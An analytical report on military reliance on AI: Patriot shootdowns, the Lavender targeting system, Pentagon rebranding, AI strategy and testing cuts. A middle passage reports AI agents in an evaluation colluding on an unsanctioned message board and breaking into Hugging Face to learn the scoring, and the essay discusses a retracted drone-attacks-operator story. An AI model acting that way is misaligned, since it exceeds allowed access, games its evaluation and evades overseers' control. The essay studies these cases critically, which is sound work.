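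The story also requires a simulation in which the drone can attack its own operator, and does so often enough during training to learn that this raises its score. A drone that can only steer toward objects its camera has marked as missile launchers does not have that option. Hamilton's retraction means the story is not evidence that a military drone ever behaved this way, but it does not refute the argument about scoring rules.

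### The Super Intelligence Office

President Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025 (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, 2026). On September 29, 2026, he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The stated reason was that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology.

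Outside observers suggested other motives. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, saw real concern in the White House that a backlash against AI could slow economic growth and give China technological dominance, according to eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026). *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) also describes the label as an attempt to change the narrative.

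The Pentagon followed on November 13 by renaming the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes the office's head, Cameron Stanley, as saying, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes." The office's programs continue as before.

One objection to the government's rebranding of AI as "super intelligence" is that the name is inaccurate. Researchers and companies usually use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far exceed human abilities. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the government's term more aspirational than accurate. The opinion piece *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* (Litt, 2026) argues that people already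 put too much emphasis on "intelligence" and too little on "artifice".

Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order defines Super Intelligence by reusing the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set. The vehicle detector trained in New Zealand therefore qualifies, even if it misses many trucks in Utah. A requirements officer cannot tell from the label "SI tool" how good a product is. An officer who takes the label literally might expect the product to outperform a person at everything, which is an extreme version of the inference from AlphaGo.

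There is no evidence that the new name has changed any purchase or approval, and it is too recent for much evidence to exist. Agencies have not adopted it consistently, and Giella found both terms on the same government web pages.

Former officials interviewed for *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) had a more practical complaint. The office's redesigned website listed only two leaders, and the Pentagon would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, its main AI platform for command and targeting. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, said that this "isn't a minor detail". If a unit finds that Maven is mislabeling trucks, it needs to know who can fix the problem and who is answerable for it. The redesign came with the office's new name, but changing the name did not require removing the list of officials.

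### Where human terms help

Johnson also argues for some anthropomorphism. A pilot who flies alongside an autonomous drone has to anticipate its next move within seconds, and people are good at anticipating what others intend. "It's trying to get behind the target" is quicker to think and to say over the radio than a description of the flight path. If engineers design the drone so that its movements make its next action obvious, the pilot will usually predict that action correctly. The experiment with the synthetic pilot partly supports this argument, since personification seemed to make communication easier but did not detectably improve performance.

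The pilot and the drone have presumably trained together in conditions much like the ones they now face. An official deciding whether to send the drone to a new theater has to predict what it will do in conditions where nobody has flown it, and the pilot's shorthand may not help with that.

A stronger reply is based on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, the independent evaluator METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR described their conduct in terms of motive, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

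Brookings objects to saying that AI systems "scheme" or "want" things, and states that such systems have no intent. Whatever its philosophical merits, that view could badly mislead a security officer who uses it to predict what a system will do. Officers who think of an agent as a text generator may assume that blocking one route out of a network is enough to contain it, while those who think of it as pursuing a goal will expect it to look for another route, and will test for that before they connect it to anything important.

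### Choosing the picture that predicts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described different ways of predicting what a thing will do, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Someone who takes the design stance predicts that a thing will do what its makers designed it to do. For example, people can predict that an alarm clock will ring at the set time without understanding its gears. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as an agent with beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those goals, given its beliefs. Dennett's best-known example is a chess computer. An opponent who knows nothing about its program can still predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and can see the board.

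Dennett judges a stance largely by how well it predicts, so an official can use the intentional stance without first deciding whether an agent really wants anything. The intentional stance also assumes much less than the humanlike assumption does. A player can expect the chess computer to take an undefended queen without expecting it to notice a fire in the room.

The software assumption is roughly the design stance applied to a complete specification. A learned system has no such specification, so the best substitute is to ask what data it trained on and what the training rewarded. Those questions work well for the vehicle detector. It doesn't help to say that the detector wants to find trucks, because that description would apply equally in Utah and Selwyn.

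| What an official has to predict | More useful stance | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a detector will find trucks over sand | Design | Which images it trained on, and how it scores over sand |
| Whether a planning aid's stated reason really mattered | Design | Whether the recommendation changes when that fact changes |
| What an agent will do when it loses a permission | Intentional | What its training rewarded, and whether it tries another route in tests |
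| Whether an agent will notice that a map is out of date | Neither is dependable | How often it noticed errors that testers planted |

The intentional stance can still mislead an official who assumes that the agent has human goals. A person who broke into an evaluation would probably want the answers, and investigators who assumed the same of OpenAI's agents might have secured the answer keys and left the scoring rules exposed. METR's finding makes more sense if the agents' training had rewarded high scores, because an agent with access to the scoring rules can earn a higher score without stealing answers. An official approving an agent for a military network should therefore ask the vendor what the agent's training rewarded, and have testers block the agent's access partway through a task and watch what it does next.

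## What has happened when militaries relied on automated judgment in war?

Laboratory studies of automation bias can measure how often people follow wrong advice, but their participants risk nothing by following it. Evidence from war is more realistic but harder to interpret, because militaries classify much of it and several things usually go wrong at once. The best-documented case is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which involved no machine learning.

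### Patriot and the two aircraft

Patriot finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Engineers wrote its rules for identifying objects, so the system did not learn them from data. The rules use information including an object's flight path and whether it answers a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

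In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work as an engineering psychologist on the Patriot missile system. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system designed to intercept the first wave of missiles in a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. The Army initially instructed units not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through every step, so crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. In Hawley's account, the Army came out of that war overconfident in Patriot, then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

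In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defense role, but crews could fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 60 American and allied Patriot units in the theater. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage. The board called this a substantial success. Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

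On the night of March 22, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. Patriot sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The crew fired, as the rules of engagement allowed, and the missile killed both airmen.

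The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The battery could have tried a second, simpler IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

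The British inquiry put the crew's decision time at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments. A crew with a working link might have used a minute to ask headquarters whether any friendly aircraft were due, but in ten seconds it could have done little except accept or reject the label on the screen.

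After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to review targets before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made them ready. Later in the war, a radar reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for a ballistic missile, the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18.

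Hawley's 2007 report gives a simpler account, that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. If the later account is right, Patriot did not misclassify the jet, because the track it was following did not correspond to a real object. The Defense Science Board cautions that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, reasoning that there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

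### Why the crews trusted Patriot

The Pentagon's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to the aircraft's failed IFF. The failed IFF was only part of the cause. The British inquiry also listed Patriot's classification criteria, its rules of engagement, crew training and the planning of aircraft routes as contributing factors. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, to fit the weapons Iraq was known to have.

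The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems performed very poorly, as they had in many training exercises. The air-defense systems shared information about what they detected much less effectively than people assumed. Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, with crews "trained to trust the system's software", was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were only nine missiles to engage and about 41,000 friendly flights.

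Patriot units encountered so many friendly aircraft that even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. The board estimated that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made one million such observations, the two shootdowns amount to an error rate of one in 500,000. Since *n* trials without an error support an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the error rate, testers would have needed 1.5 million error-free trials to show that Patriot was that safe. But American units fired on only 11 tracks during the war, and two of those were friendly aircraft, so 18% of engagements were against friends. An officer who heard that percentage would want the system switched off, even though the error rate per observation would make it seem nearly perfect.

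The Army had some warning, because a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying objects (Hawley, 2007). Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach training or tactics. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the errors but never tested whether they could. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. In a July 2003 briefing, the Army admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some of its officers' skills in tracking aircraft (quoted in Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

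The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight of major actions, with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley also recommended this at first but later became more pessimistic. People are poor at watching a machine for hours and then taking over within seconds, and an operator with too little training adds hardly any protection. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's assessment, described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. A crew that distrusts the system can also be dangerous, because it might hold back necessary shots during a mass missile attack.

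The Army changed Patriot's chain of command for firing decisions and began teaching crews to question the system's labels. But in a 2006 test of new software, simulated friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent", and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar ones still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### What a system with written rules can show

Patriot ran ordinary software, so its users could not have held the software assumption, which is a mistaken belief about learned systems. In the Tornado's case, the software followed its specification. The aircraft met the written criteria for an anti-radiation missile, but those criteria were wrong for that airspace. Patriot's users seem to have believed that rules which had worked against Scuds would also work among thousands of friendly aircraft. That belief can be wrong whether people wrote the rules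 or training produced them. There is no sign that anyone thought of Patriot as a person.

The case therefore shows that soldiers can rely too heavily on a machine without misunderstanding machine learning. Expertise in neural networks would not have helped an officer in that battery. The case also shows that an unchanged system can become dangerous in new conditions, much as the vehicle detector does in Utah.

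The Patriot case cannot show how learned systems fail, or whether officers who understood them better would use them better. The British inquiry could read Patriot's criteria, see that they were too broad and recommend narrower ones. If Patriot had used a neural network, the inquiry would have had no such criteria to read. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases in a theory of how flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents. That theory also suits a system whose faults were in its written design.

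### What six Israeli officers said about Lavender

Lavender is, by most accounts, a machine-learning system. The main source on it is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

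In their account, Lavender gives nearly every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely that person is to be a militant. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to identify people who resemble them. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a possible target. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people.

At first, the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the system had marked someone. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

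Abraham (2024) explains in *Lavender*, an authorized Spanish edition of the investigation, that the army checked for a man's voice because it assumed the groups' armed wings had no women in them, so a marked woman was probably a mistake. But B. told Abraham that most errors came from phones that had passed to a new owner. A militant might give a phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and Lavender would then mark that person. The voice check would miss these errors if the new owner was also a man.

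### What the army denies

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It said the system in question was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. The IDF's directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

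The denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture that an army officer gave in February 2023, before the war. The officer, who headed data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The officer also said that people made the final decisions.

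| Claim | Support | The army's position |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200 has a learned system that rates people as suspected militants | Filmed lecture by one of its senior officers | Denies using AI to identify operatives |
| A sample check found about 90% of marked people affiliated with Hamas | Anonymous officers | No direct reply in its statement |
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on a target | Anonymous officers | Directives require an independent examination |
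| The army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant | Two of the anonymous officers | It assesses each strike individually |

Only the claim in the first row is well established, and even there the link between the lecture and the name "Lavender" is an inference. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tool, or how far it combined the results with other intelligence. Meyer (2024), in the Fortune article *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, notes that the magazine could not verify the officers' accounts. The accounts are still more than rumor, because all six officers had worked with such systems and some defended the practices they described.

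Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two sides' accounts at least partly consistent. Both could be accurate about the review of targets, because the army describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. Analysts can follow a rule to examine every target and still spend very little time on each. The dispute over the word "database" matters less than it might seem, because a table of scores is a database and an officer can still rely on it too heavily.

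### A 90% result and a moving threshold

If the officers' account is right, the army took a random sample of the system's real output, from the war in which it planned to use the system, and had people check the results. Many buyers of machine learning systems neglect to do this. The check measured precision, the share of people marked as militants who really were militants, which is what a targeting officer most needs to know. A sample of several hundred marked people is enough for a fairly close estimate.

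Human Rights Watch objects that the tool's method relies largely on guesswork. The lecture described positive-unlabeled learning, in which a model learns from some people already labeled as militants and a much larger group with no labels. Because nobody knows how many of the unlabeled people are militants, nobody can calculate the error rate from the training data alone. But people with good independent evidence can estimate it by checking a random sample. The objection is therefore stronger against using the scores unchecked than against the method itself.

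The army's reported use of the result is harder to defend. B. said that on days when the system produced no targets with high enough scores, officers attacked at a lower threshold. Suppose 10,000 people score above the original threshold and 9,000 of them are militants. If lowering the threshold adds another 10,000 people, of whom only 5,000 are militants, the system's precision falls from 90% to 70%, and it is just 50% for the people added. The original check of the system's precision would not apply to this longer list, even though the model is the same.

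The definition of "militant" reportedly changed as well. B. recalled periods when it was broad enough to include police officers and civil defense workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry whom the source did not consider militants. A model trained on such examples will tend to label other people as militants if they communicate the way civil servants do. If the officers who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted some of those labels as correct.

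The war may have made the scores less reliable. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes a similar "target machine" and lists frequent changes of phone or address among the behaviors that could raise a person's score. In peacetime, those changes might help distinguish militants from civilians. During the bombing, Gazans lost phones, lent them to relatives and fled their homes, so the same behavior would have become common among civilians. Whether Lavender uses those features is not publicly known, but if it does, this is distribution shift. A check two weeks into the war would have detected some of the effect but not later changes.

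Even if the 90% figure held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, about 3,700 of them were not militants. That would be under 0.2% of Gaza's other residents, so the system could wrongly mark a very small share of the people it scored and still put thousands in danger. The 3,700 is an estimate of people wrongly marked, and neither the officers nor the army has said how many people died because of Lavender's errors.

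Many of the reported deaths would not have resulted from the model's errors. The officers said that the army preferred to bomb suspected militants at home, often with unguided bombs, and two of them said it would accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. In 100 such strikes, a 10% error rate means that ten of the people targeted were not militants. At 15 deaths per strike, the limit would have allowed up to 1,350 civilian deaths in the other 90 strikes. A perfect classifier would not have changed that limit, though the figure is a maximum and not an estimate of how many died.

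### Twenty seconds per target

Common Dreams quotes B. as saying that the 20-second checks came to "dozens of them every day". As a rough estimate, if "dozens" means 48, the checks took 16 minutes a day in total. An eight-hour shift divided evenly among 48 targets would have allowed 10 minutes for each, or 30 times as long.

That assumes B. had no other duties, which is unlikely, and that targets arrived at a steady rate. It also covers only one officer. Reviewing each of the 37,000 people on the whole list once, for ten minutes, would take about 6,200 hours, or 26 analysts working eight hours a day for 30 days. At 20 seconds per person, one analyst working the same hours could finish in 26 days.

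Twenty-six analysts is not many for a national intelligence service in a major war, though each would have needed to know the language and the intelligence files. If the figures are roughly right, the number of targets did not by itself force the army to settle for 20 seconds per target. One officer explained that it was not worth investing staff and time in a junior militant. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* likewise concludes that the army used AI in the war more for speed than for accuracy.

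Ten minutes would help only if the analyst had evidence to check. An officer who saw only a score and a name could not learn from them that the phone had changed hands, even with an hour to review them. Recent recordings or a second source on who was using the phone might have revealed the change quickly.

### "As if it were a human decision"

Abraham reports that officers treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision". The phrase describes how much authority the output had. It doesn't show that the officers thought Lavender understood who was a militant, and the rest of the testimony mostly suggests they didn't make this humanlike assumption.

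B. trusted the machine partly because it was not a person. Everyone in the unit had lost someone on October 7, and B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," B. said. An officer who thinks this way may overlook the feelings and definitions of the people who chose the training data and the threshold, but does not think of the machine as a colleague.

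The officers do not seem to have held the software assumption in its plain form either. They expected errors and knew roughly how many. One said that mistakes "were treated statistically", which describes a learned system better than many procurement documents do. They came closest to the assumption when they relied on one early check of a list whose threshold and definition kept changing. Even then, B. understood that lowering the threshold would add more people who posed no danger to soldiers.

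The testimony describes people who knew a good deal about Lavender's errors and accepted them. But it comes from officers who used the system, not from the commanders who approved its wider use. Those commanders may have understood less, or may have heard the 90% figure without hearing about the threshold.

### A language model in the campaign against Iran

In Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System included a language model. A wrong target in such a system can have several causes. An image detector can mark the wrong building, or a database can hold a description that was correct five years ago but no longer is. The language model can leave a warning out of its summary, or an analyst can misread a correct summary. People outside the military cannot tell from the damage which of these errors occurred, so a mistaken strike in the campaign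 is evidence about AI only if an inquiry traces it to the software's output.

An assurance that a human approved every target would be weak evidence of effective oversight. Patriot's crews could have stopped their missiles, and the Israeli officers approved each name. The time reviewers had and their access to the original evidence matter more, because a reviewer who reads only the model's summary cannot notice what it left out.

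The pace of a campaign is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people reviewed the targets. Suppose a force strikes 1,000 targets in a day and two people must review each one. Fifty reviewers working 12 hours each would have 18 minutes per review, and ten reviewers would have less than four. A few minutes might be enough to confirm that nothing had changed at an air base if planners had studied it for years before the war, but reviewers would have only those minutes to assess a mobile launcher that a drone found that morning.

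Commanders' use of a language model in this way does not show which assumption, if either, they held. Their test records and instructions would be better evidence. They may have held the software assumption if they tested one version of the model and then used its replacement without testing it. They may have held the humanlike assumption if they expected a model that writes good summaries to also notice an outdated target file without being asked, as an experienced analyst might.

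## Is misunderstanding the cause, or are haste and incentives?

A commander who replaces a tested model with an untested one may not realize that the new model could behave differently, or may know this and go ahead because a superior has set a deadline. Outsiders would see the same mistake in both cases, but a course on machine learning could help only in the first.

Misunderstanding caused an error if the same official, with the same deadline, budget and staff, would have decided differently after seeing an accurate forecast of how the system would behave. Nobody can rerun a real purchase to test this, so investigators have to rely on what officials wrote at the time, what precautions they took, and how similar programs turned out.

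### Four rival explanations

Suppose a program manager sends the vehicle detector, tested only over Selwyn, to a unit in terrain like Utah's. The manager may hold the software assumption, but there are at least four other possible explanations for the decision.

The manager may expect the detector to do worse in Utah and accept this because the unit has nothing better. People who knowingly take a risk tend to leave evidence that they knew. In the file, the manager might name the expected failure, restrict how the unit uses the detector, or ask the unit to report missed vehicles, since such precautions take little effort. The Israeli officers who described Lavender fit this explanation fairly well, because they could give its approximate error rate.

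The vendor may have tested the detector over desert and withheld the bad scores. The manager would then misjudge this detector despite understanding learned systems in general. An investigator could check by comparing the vendor's internal results with those in the government's file. But vendors don't always oversell. Anthropic told the department that its models were not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and the department still wanted the restriction on that use removed.

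A manager may suspect a problem but have nobody to investigate it. In GAO's review of AI purchases, some officials had trouble finding data scientists to evaluate contractors' proposals, according to HSToday. If staff shortages cause these errors, programs with enough testers should make fewer of them, even when their leaders know no more about machine learning.

Finally, the manager may be following a policy that was written for other technology and calls for one round of tests before acceptance. If so, errors should be more common under the older policies. The department's rules for software already encourage repeated testing more than its rules for most weapons do, so researchers could compare similar detectors bought under each set of rules. No such comparison appears to exist.

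| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What would prevent the next error |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken mental model | Written forecasts that turn out wrong, and surprise at the result | An accurate forecast before the decision |
| Knowing acceptance of risk | A file that names the failure and limits the damage | Different priorities |
| Vendor's influence | Bad results that the vendor had and the buyer lacked | Independent tests |
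| Too few staff | Fewer errors in well-staffed programs with similar leaders | Hiring |
| Outdated rules | More errors under older policies | New rules |

The explanations overlap. A manager with no expert to ask is more likely to misunderstand the system, and an outdated rule can preserve a misunderstanding long after the people who wrote it have retired. Incentives also affect what people learn. An official whose superiors rank programs by speed has little reason to look for results that would cause a delay, and so may be truly unaware of the problem in Utah.

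### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) made speed an explicit goal in its AI strategy, a memorandum from Hegseth dated January 9. The strategy makes the 30-day target for deploying new models "a primary procurement criterion". In each of seven flagship projects, users must carry out a first demonstration within six months. The projects include GenAI.mil, which gives three million staff access to commercial models, and a network of AI agents for battle management. The CDAO ranks a wider group of projects by speed and impact. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions.

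Hegseth also ordered the under secretary for research and engineering to set up the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not set by law. Congress requires some operational and live-fire testing by law, so the board cannot waive it. But the department's manual on operational testing of AI is policy, and the board could presumably waive parts of it. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers.

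The under secretary who runs the board also shares responsibility for the department's test policies. When GAO recommended changes to those policies in December 2025, it addressed them to this official and the director of DOT&E. A program manager who thinks a test is pointless can take the complaint to an office that helps write the rules and can set them aside. That may be efficient if the office understands the test's purpose.

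Hegseth may not regard testing itself as an obstacle. The strategy calls for eliminating "blockers to" data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation, among other things. Read literally, that would mean making tests easier to carry out. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is one of those policies. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth used similar wording in a speech, saying that barriers to such activities "are now treated as operational risks".

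The best evidence that leaders accept the risk knowingly is Hegseth's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." To AI researchers, "alignment" means how well a model's behavior matches what people want. If Hegseth meant that, he knew of a real weakness in these systems and decided to accept it. But officials also use the word for agreement among offices, and the strategy does not define it. Either way, the public text has no estimate of how often a model might fail or how much harm a failure would do, though a classified annex may contain more.

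Hegseth's statement that frontier models are "becoming smarter and more robust every day" is closer to a mistaken mental model. It is broadly true of the field, but it doesn't follow that the newest model is better at a particular unit's task. An official who understood this could still want new models within 30 days, but would want someone to test the old and new models on the unit's own tasks first. The strategy doesn't mention such a test. It is hard to tell whether Hegseth overlooked the need for one or left it to others, because a short memorandum meant to change a bureaucracy's habits is unlikely to cover everything its author believes.

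### The June 2026 memorandum

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on June 5, replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. That interpretation fits well with the opening of NSPM-11, where Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", but the rest of the memorandum is more mixed.

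The White House memorandum requires AI systems to be rigorously tested and to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The White House therefore knew about something very like distribution shift when it wrote the memorandum. A detector that met this definition would have to work tolerably in Utah even if the government had bought it for Selwyn.

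The definition of reliability is less suited to a learned system. It requires a system to perform "without failure, under given conditions", but a vehicle detector will always make some errors, even over familiar ground. A tester would have to turn the phrase into an acceptable error rate.

Trump gave officials 120 days, until October 3, to develop a curriculum on AI that covers its limitations and to submit standard testing methods for review. They had the same 120 days to speed up the purchase of new models, so the methods might arrive after the models they were meant for, even if everyone met the deadline. Still, the orders suggest that some of the administration's staff know the limits of learned systems well, although a department can ignore a good definition if nobody has time to apply it.

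### Fewer testers, and 173 programs

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30. Contractor support ended within seven days. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), staffing had risen to 45 positions by September 2025. Hegseth expected the changes to save $300 million a year and said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons.

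GAO concluded in June 2026 that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programs on its 2025 list. Staff who assess individual programs told GAO they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. A halt to a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They also had fewer secure rooms for classified work. GAO credits the changes with streamlining some processes.

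The list had shrunk from 265 programs to 173 in a year, partly for ordinary reasons such as cancellation or the end of testing. (Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 173 as the number before the removals, but the other accounts of GAO's findings give it as the number after.) There were about two programs per authorized civilian position before the cuts, and nearly four with 45 positions. This ratio measures workload only roughly, because the positions include administrative staff and exclude military staff.

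Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. The staff warned of weapons arriving with "undocumented" shortfalls, and such shortfalls may take years to come to light. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that the cuts were harmless, though it isn't evidence that they did damage.

A misunderstanding of machine learning cannot be the main reason for these cuts, because they affected the testing of ships and missiles as well as AI, but it might have influenced which parts of the office survived. Hegseth's reorganization eliminated the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, while new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the rest. Leaders who thought machine learning systems needed unusual amounts of testing might have protected that directorate. But it is not public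 how much of its work concerned AI or who took that work over.

The leaders probably did not weigh the risk carefully, either. Congress asked for a report on how the reorganization affected testing, and DOT&E had missed the deadline as of May 2026. In an August letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), members of the armed services committees complained that the department had never provided an analysis to justify the cuts. They also asked whether industry representatives had helped choose which programs left the list. Such involvement would be evidence of vendors' influence, but it has not been confirmed.

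### What GAO found in ten AI projects

GAO's October 2026 audit comes closer to the causes of errors in overseeing AI specifically. The department calls its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI," and in 2022 it set out 64 lines of effort to put the approach into practice. GAO notes that the approach was also supposed to speed up adoption, because people hesitate to use systems they don't trust.

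The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the armed services within it, and asked each about one AI project. Their sample included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. Ten projects cannot represent all of those, and GAO warns against generalizing from them. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the main results:

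| Question about the project | Answers from ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Has the organization set up oversight bodies in its guidance, or begun to? | Nine had |

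The answers about monitoring and risks matter most for a learned system, because its performance can decline in unfamiliar terrain without any sign. Creating a committee was easier for the organizations than working out how a particular system might fail. Still, seven of ten expected continuous monitoring, more than one would predict if most officials thought a system kept performing as well as it did in its tests.

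Progress on the 2022 plan was also slow. In April 2026, the department had finished 35 of the 64 lines of effort, or about 55%. It had aimed for 56% by the end of fiscal year 2024 and 76% a year later, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The CDAO counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether they made AI systems more trustworthy. One of the first tasks finished required each organization to designate or hire a Responsible AI lead, which it could do by adding the title to someone's existing job.

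The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which was supposed to help, had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026. A working council on the subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that CDAO officials blamed the gap on other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four organizations told GAO that they ran into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The council still has no charter, and GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

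### Did officials not know, disagree or lack the means?

The survey answers do not show why the guidelines went unmet. Four respondents reported no matching requirements. Each may have been unaware of the tenets, thought them irrelevant to the project, or had nobody to write the requirements. The three who did not know about monitoring may have been working on systems so new that nobody had planned it yet. A follow-up question offering these reasons would have been useful.

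The people running projects show little sign of disagreement. Officials at four organizations wanted more help from the council, and the department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. Accepting a recommendation is easy, though, and GAO had not confirmed any action on either by late October.

Disagreement is easier to find among senior leaders. The Responsible AI section of Hegseth's January strategy, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", is about removing ideological "tuning" and vendors' usage restrictions from models. It leaves out the monitoring and risk assessment that GAO asked about and requires the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy.

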